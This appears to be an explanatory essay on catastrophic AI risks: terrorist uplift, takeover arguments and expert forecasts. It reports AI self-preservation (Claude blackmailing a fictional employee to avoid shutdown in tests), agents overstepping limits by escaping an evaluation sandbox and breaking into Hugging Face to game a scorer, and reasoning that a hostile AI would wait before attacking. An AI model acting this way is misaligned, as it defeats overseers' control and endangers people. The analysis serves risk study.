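Drones have since become cheaper and better. The Combating Terrorism Center's *On the Horizon* argues that advances from the war in Ukraine are making it easier for violent groups to attack in larger numbers, at higher speed and from further away. That makes a repeat of Islamic State's campaign more likely, and it would probably be deadlier. An attack with tens of thousands of drones would still need a supply chain that nobody noticed.

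Most terrorists have also had little reason to try. In 2016 one man with guns and no training from a terrorist group killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five, and the FBI concluded that a leading American expert on biological weapons had sent them. On New Year's Day 2025, a man in New Orleans killed 14 people with a truck, about as many as the officials thought Islamic State had killed with bomb-dropping drones.

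### Does AI supply what they lacked?

Amodei argues that a massacre needs both a motive and the ability to carry it out, and that the two rarely occur together. A person able to make a terrible weapon usually has a long education, a disciplined character and a career to lose, while the people who most want to kill at random tend to lack the patience or skill. If AI could guide an ordinary person through the work, as technical support guides someone through a computer problem, people with the motive would gain the ability.

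Some invented figures show why this worries him:

expected attacks = people with the skill × share who would attack × chance of managing everything else

Suppose one person in a million would commit a massacre if they could. If 10,000 people have the skill, the expected number of would-be attackers among them is 0.01, so there is probably none. If AI gives the skill to 100 million people, the expected number rises to 100. If only one in 1,000 of these would-be attackers could also get the materials, stay hidden and carry out the plan, the expected number of attacks falls to 0.1. The disagreement is mostly about this last factor, which includes the obstacles that held Aum back.

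How much AI would help depends on the scenario. For a drone massacre, AI can write software and plan purchases, but someone still has to buy, store and move the drones. Amodei's argument is strongest for cyberattacks, since the attacker needs little except skill and computing time. But he is less worried about cyberattacks than about biology, because they are less likely to kill people and defenders have some hope of keeping up. Nobody knows how to make grey goo, so an AI would first have to work that out. The same is true of mirror life, which Amodei thinks a far more capable AI might learn how to create.

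AI might also help plotters keep their plans secret. If each of 12 conspirators had an independent 5% chance of giving the plot away, the chance that at least one did would be about 46%. With two conspirators it would be about 10%, so an AI that replaced ten specialists would make a plot much harder to discover. A company can monitor how people use its AI, which is how Anthropic caught the hackers who misused its model in 2025, but nobody can monitor an open-weight model running on a plotter's own computer.

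Terrorists have already started to use AI. In interviews described in CTC Sentinel, 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram told Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University that the group had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives. None of this involved weapons of mass destruction. Islamic State members had trained them in person, so even the use of AI depended partly on an existing organisation. In a separate test of 27 AI models by the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, about a third gave "real assistance" with making a weapon of mass destruction or planning an attack with one. That result is worrying for safeguards, but the test didn't measure whether anyone could have made the weapon or carried out the attack.

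Amodei thinks the best objection to his argument is that most disturbed loners may lack the patience for a plot lasting months, even with an AI to guide them. He rarely hears this objection, and he doesn't find it very reassuring, because organised terrorists such as the 9/11 hijackers have been willing to prepare for a long time.

### Why an AI might attack for its own ends

In the classic argument, an AI could attack people without hating them, as a step towards some other goal. Suppose someone gives a very capable system a large, open-ended goal, such as making a company as rich as possible. The system will fail if people switch it off or change its goal, and it will do less well if they compete with it for money and computers. Disabling human opposition would therefore help, just as much as it would if the goal were curing disease or proving theorems. Philosophers call this instrumental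 convergence, because very different goals lead to some of the same intermediate steps. The argument is much weaker for a small goal that the system can finish quickly.

A newer version of the argument is that an AI trained on many tasks may learn to seek power in general, if gaining power helps with most of them. Amodei calls this a "vague conceptual argument" that people mistake for proof. In his experience, AI models don't pursue one goal single-mindedly. They pick up a range of humanlike characters from the text they learn from, and training strengthens some of these over others.

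Amodei still thinks an AI might turn on people for other reasons. It might copy the rebellious machines in science fiction, or take some moral idea so far that it kills people. In laboratory tests, Anthropic's Claude sometimes blackmailed a fictional employee to avoid being shut down, and other companies' models often did the same. Critics answer that the researchers set up these situations to produce bad behaviour. Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar situations that nobody has noticed.

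Even a hostile AI would have practical reasons not to attack. It would run on computers that need electricity, cooling, spare parts and technicians. A lasting national blackout could disable the AI along with its enemies, and self-replicating nanomachines might consume the factories that make its chips. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND studied how an AI might exterminate humanity by other means, namely nuclear war, disease and climate change. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he lists four things it would need: the aim of causing extinction, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to win human help and avoid discovery, and the ability to keep going without people. He concludes that exterminating humanity would be very hard for an AI, but finds it plausible that someone could create one with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

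None of the three scenarios requires human extinction. An AI that only needed people out of its way could stop well short of killing everyone. Amodei also points out that an AI might take over existing robots or act through people, who already often follow instructions from someone they have never met.

An open attack would also be risky for the AI. Suppose it expects to achieve 60% of its goal by cooperating, all of it by winning a war, and none of it by losing. Attacking makes sense only if its chance of winning is above 60%. Today's systems would have a far lower chance. But that is a reason for a hostile AI to wait while people give it more work and more machines. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* makes the related point, in reply to Vermeer, that once people had lost control, an AI could take as long as it liked. A drone attack or blackout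 might then come at the end of a takeover, if at all.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a cybersecurity evaluation that was supposed to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored so they could trick the scorer, rather than stealing the answers.

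The incident is strong evidence that AI agents can attack a real company when no human wants them to. About 700 agents took part, and METR found that agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot". The incident also supports part of the argument about instrumental goals, because agents pursuing only a test score sought access to other people's computers.

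The incident is not evidence that the agents had catastrophic aims. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". OpenAI had loosened the models' usual safeguards for the test. The agents also depended on OpenAI's computers throughout, and the company could still identify the model responsible and control its access (Fortune, 2026). Because OpenAI could regain control, the incident doesn't meet the stricter definition of loss of control.

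Experts disagree about whether the agents went "rogue". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor quoted in Stokel-Walker's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (2026), said they had done what they were asked, but cheated. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, accepted the word if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, but not if it means the model had developed malicious goals. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* argues that attempts to play down the incident overlook the main point, which is that a misaligned AI did go rogue.

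Ajeya Cotra, another of the investigators, was more alarmed. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. She was struck that some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the others. She expected that within about six months AI agents would be capable of running a hidden operation inside an AI company, and that the operation might then draw in newer models and spread. Her percentage is a personal impression, and nobody knows how to measure how close AI is to a takeover. The agents in the attack showed no sign of the long-term plan that her scenario needs.

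For infrastructure, the more immediate danger is an accident. AI agents trying to pass a test or do an ordinary job might break into a hospital or a water company and unintentionally damage something. Just Security warns that a state's own cyber weapons could be worse, because a government would build such agents to get past defences and keep working when an enemy tried to stop them. If one departed from its orders, its operators might find it as hard to stop as an enemy would.

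## How likely do experts think these catastrophes are?

Nobody has published a well-supported probability for any of the three scenarios as a whole. Experts and forecasters have instead estimated the chance of related events, such as a cyberattack costing more than $15 billion (14% within a year, according to one group in April 2026). The best-known figures for nanotechnology date from 2008. It is far too early to check long-range estimates like these, so they are mainly a record of what informed people believed.

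### The Oxford survey of 2008

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, asked people at a conference in Oxford for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. These were some of the median answers:

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
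| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

The median estimate for extinction from any cause was 19%. Respondents thought nanotechnology weapons were as likely as AI to end humanity, and five times as likely as nuclear war. They thought a nanotechnology accident, the item closest to the original grey goo story, was a tenth as likely as nanotechnology weapons to cause extinction. The survey had no question about drones or cyberattacks, but respondents could add risks, and one suggestion was "high-tech asymmetric war attacking brittle IT-based societies".

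Sandberg and Bostrom warned readers to treat the results with caution. The survey was informal, and they did not report how many people answered. They also left out blank answers, though some people may have skipped a question because they thought the chance was zero. If twenty people gave figures and ten more left the question blank to mean zero, counting those zeros would move the median from about the tenth-lowest of the twenty figures to about the fifth-lowest.

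People who go to a conference on global catastrophes are probably more worried about them than most scientists are. Some may also have heard the talk by Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix, who warned in their abstract (Future of Humanity Institute, *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference*) that molecular manufacturing could set off an arms race and a global war.

Later work has mostly left nanotechnology out. The Swedish Global Challenges Foundation included it in *12 Risks with infinite impact* (2015), but the five risks in its *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* are climate change, ecological collapse, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decision-making and asteroids. RAND (2024) assessed six hazards for the US Department of Homeland Security, including AI and supervolcanoes but not nanotechnology.

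One likely reason is that there are few specialists to ask and, until recently, there were few new experiments to ask them about. Some people who still fear nanotechnology, such as Yudkowsky, also expect a superhuman AI to invent it, so a survey would probably count their worry under AI. The 5% from 2008 is therefore a poor guide to what specialists think now. The lack of newer surveys doesn't mean specialists have re-examined grey goo and ruled it out, so the case against it has to rest on chemistry and energy.

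### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get better estimates by having people debate their forecasts. It ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 169 participants according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some were experts on particular dangers, such as nuclear weapons, biology or AI. The others were superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events over short periods. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

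*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert saw a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster saw 9% and 1%. A catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, from any cause. The gap was proportionally wider for extinction caused by AI, where the median forecasts were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, the tournament's organisers had hoped that the two groups would converge, but they didn't.

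By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI, superforecasters by more. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and experts had given 8.6%.

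This is only a weak reason to distrust the superforecasters' low figures for AI. Across all the scored questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people with better short-term records did not hold consistently different views about long-term risk. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. Someone who misjudges how fast AI improves can still be right about how much harm it will do.

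Forecasters have made a similar mistake about hacking. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives two likely reasons why they poorly predicted AI scores on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. Many did not extend the existing trend, and they expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores that might attract scrutiny.

### Surveys of harm from AI

In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds, according to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that they gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. The highest figure in Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) is 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. With cost-effective precautions,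 that figure fell to 12%, according to MIT Sloan. Weapons and cyberattacks, rated as a single category, were among the five worst risks, and their chance of a catastrophic outcome stayed above 10% even with precautions.

That category combines cyberattacks with autonomous, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so we can't infer much from it about drones or blackouts. Catastrophe is also defined broadly, as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses even if nobody dies, or an intangible harm such as the collapse of democratic norms.

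The estimates also look high when combined. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. The risks overlap, so the total should be lower. People also tend to give higher figures when they judge the parts of a danger separately than when they judge the whole. Sandberg and Bostrom listed this "unpacking bias" as a likely problem in their own survey.

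Another panel gave lower figures. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) describes a survey from May and June 2026 about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by 2050, while superforecasters gave 70% and members of the public 35%. Experts thought that if such an event happened, there was a one-in-four chance it would be by 2031. Multiplying that by the 62% gives about a 16% chance of one by 2031.

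So the experts in the MIT study gave a higher probability to one category of risk than this panel gave to any AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Part of the difference may arise because the MIT study reports means, while the figures from this panel are medians. If nine people answer 1% and a tenth answers 90%, the median is 1% but the mean is 9.9%.

The panel most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. The cyberattack and drone swarm scenarios are therefore close to what experts worry about, though an event can meet this threshold with only 50 deaths.

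The panel also estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts' median estimates depended heavily on how far AI advances by 2030.

| AI in 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A capable assistant to human workers | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| As good as the best humans, or better, at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

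Killing a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, would take five billion drones even at 0.16 deaths per drone, the highest ratio from the air war over Ukraine. These forecasts must therefore be mostly about other dangers, such as engineered diseases or an AI takeover.

### Forecasts of particular attacks

The forecasting group Sentinel asks narrower questions with earlier deadlines. Sempere (2026) reported in April that Sentinel's forecasters saw a 14% chance, with a range of 5% to 25%, that a cyberattack or series of attacks would cause more than $15 billion in damage within a year. They pointed to three computer worms of the early 2000s that had done that much damage. Three in about 25 years is roughly 12% a year, so their estimate is only slightly above the historical rate. But all three worms spread when email was new to many people, so that rate is only a rough guide to the 2020s.

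An attack costing $15 billion would not cripple a large country. Sentinel gave only a 1.6% chance of a cyberattack followed by a fall of at least 27% in the main US share index within ten trading days.

The GovAI researcher Matthew van der Merwe estimates in *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* (GovAI, July 2026) that a cyberattack would have to black out about 100 million people for roughly a week to do $100 billion in damage. He says this would be about 10,000 times more disruptive than any cyberattack on a grid so far. The 2015 attack in Ukraine supports that comparison. If 560,000 people lost power for four hours, they lost about 2.2 million person-hours of electricity, compared with 16.8 billion in van der Merwe's blackout, or about 7,500 times as many.

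He found no single technical obstacle to such an attack. The hard part would be coordinating many different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets. An AI that let unskilled people manage this would probably be more dangerous in other ways. He gives no probability but thinks a $10 billion attack would be much easier.

In December 2025, Sentinel estimated an 8.6% chance that a drone attack would kill more than ten people in an advanced economy in 2026. If that happened, it estimated a 16% chance that one would kill more than 100. Together these give about a 1.4% chance of an attack killing more than 100 people. Combining the low ends of Sentinel's ranges gives 0.1%, and combining the high ends gives 6%, so the forecasters were very unsure. The question covered attacks by states and by drones with human pilots, but not the war in Ukraine, because the International Monetary Fund doesn't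 class Ukraine as an advanced economy.

Two other drone forecasts are weaker evidence, partly because neither was about a massacre of civilians. In Metaculus' *Will an aerial drone terrorist attack result in an injury or death* (2024), 90 forecasters gave a 7% chance that such an attack would injure or kill at least one person in the United States before 2026. A play-money market about the war in Ukraine, *Will autonomous drone swarms kill over a thousand soldiers*, stood at 42% with only 16 traders, and it counted any five drones acting together as a swarm.

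### RAND's attempt to refute its own hypothesis

Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND doubted that percentages like these were much use to governments, so in 2025 they tested a hypothesis instead. Vermeer explained in Scientific American that they started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it.

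The researchers asked whether an AI could use nuclear war, disease or climate change to kill everyone, but not whether it would want to. Extinction is very hard to cause, since a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand survivors might be enough to revive the species. The researchers concluded that nuclear war would probably not cause extinction even if an AI launched every warhead. They could not rule out extinction through disease or an extreme, deliberate change to the climate, though either would be immensely difficult to achieve.

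Readers can check the physical reasoning behind this method, which they can't do with a bare percentage. But the team studied only three of the possible routes, and did not study nanotechnology. The Existential Risk Observatory replied that an AI already in control of a population could destroy it in many ways, and noted that people have committed genocides with simple technology.

### Chained steps and alternative routes

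A detailed story can feel more likely than a vague one, even though each extra event it requires can only make it less likely. People also tend to judge an event likely if they can easily picture it, as anyone who has seen *Slaughterbots* can picture a drone massacre. Psychologists call this tendency the availability heuristic.

The attackers in such a massacre would have to obtain the drones, make the software work, hide the preparations, get everything close to a city and overcome its defences. If each of these five steps independently had an 80% chance of success, the whole plan would have about a 33% chance.

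A sceptic can misuse the same calculation by splitting a scenario into more and more steps until the overall probability is tiny. Multiplying works only if each figure is the chance of that step given that all the earlier ones have succeeded. People often judge each step in isolation instead, which can make the result badly wrong.

For example, suppose there is an 80% chance that the attackers are competent, and that competent attackers succeed at all five steps while incompetent ones fail at all five. Each step taken alone then has an 80% chance of success, but so does the whole plan. The error can also go the other way. If each step fails in a different 20% of cases, some step always fails and the plan never works. So if we know only that each of five steps has an 80% chance of success, the plan's chance could be anywhere from 0 to 80%.

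The steps of a real cyberattack would be connected in both ways. Hackers who have broken into ten power companies are probably good enough to break into an eleventh, but each break-in gives defenders another chance to notice them.

Considering only one scenario can also make a danger look too small, because the chances of several unlikely scenarios combine. If ten independent scenarios lead to the same disaster and each has a 3% chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%.

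But this works only if the routes are independent. Suppose all ten need an AI that turns against people and escapes their control, which has a 10% chance, and each route then has an independent 30% chance. Each route still has a 3% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is now 0.1 × (1 − 0.7¹⁰), or about 9.7%, and no number of extra routes could raise it above 10%. For takeover stories, arguing about the shared step is therefore usually more useful than arguing about the choice of weapon. A drone attack by a state and a blackout caused by criminals have much less in common, so the chance of at least one is closer to the sum of their separate chances.
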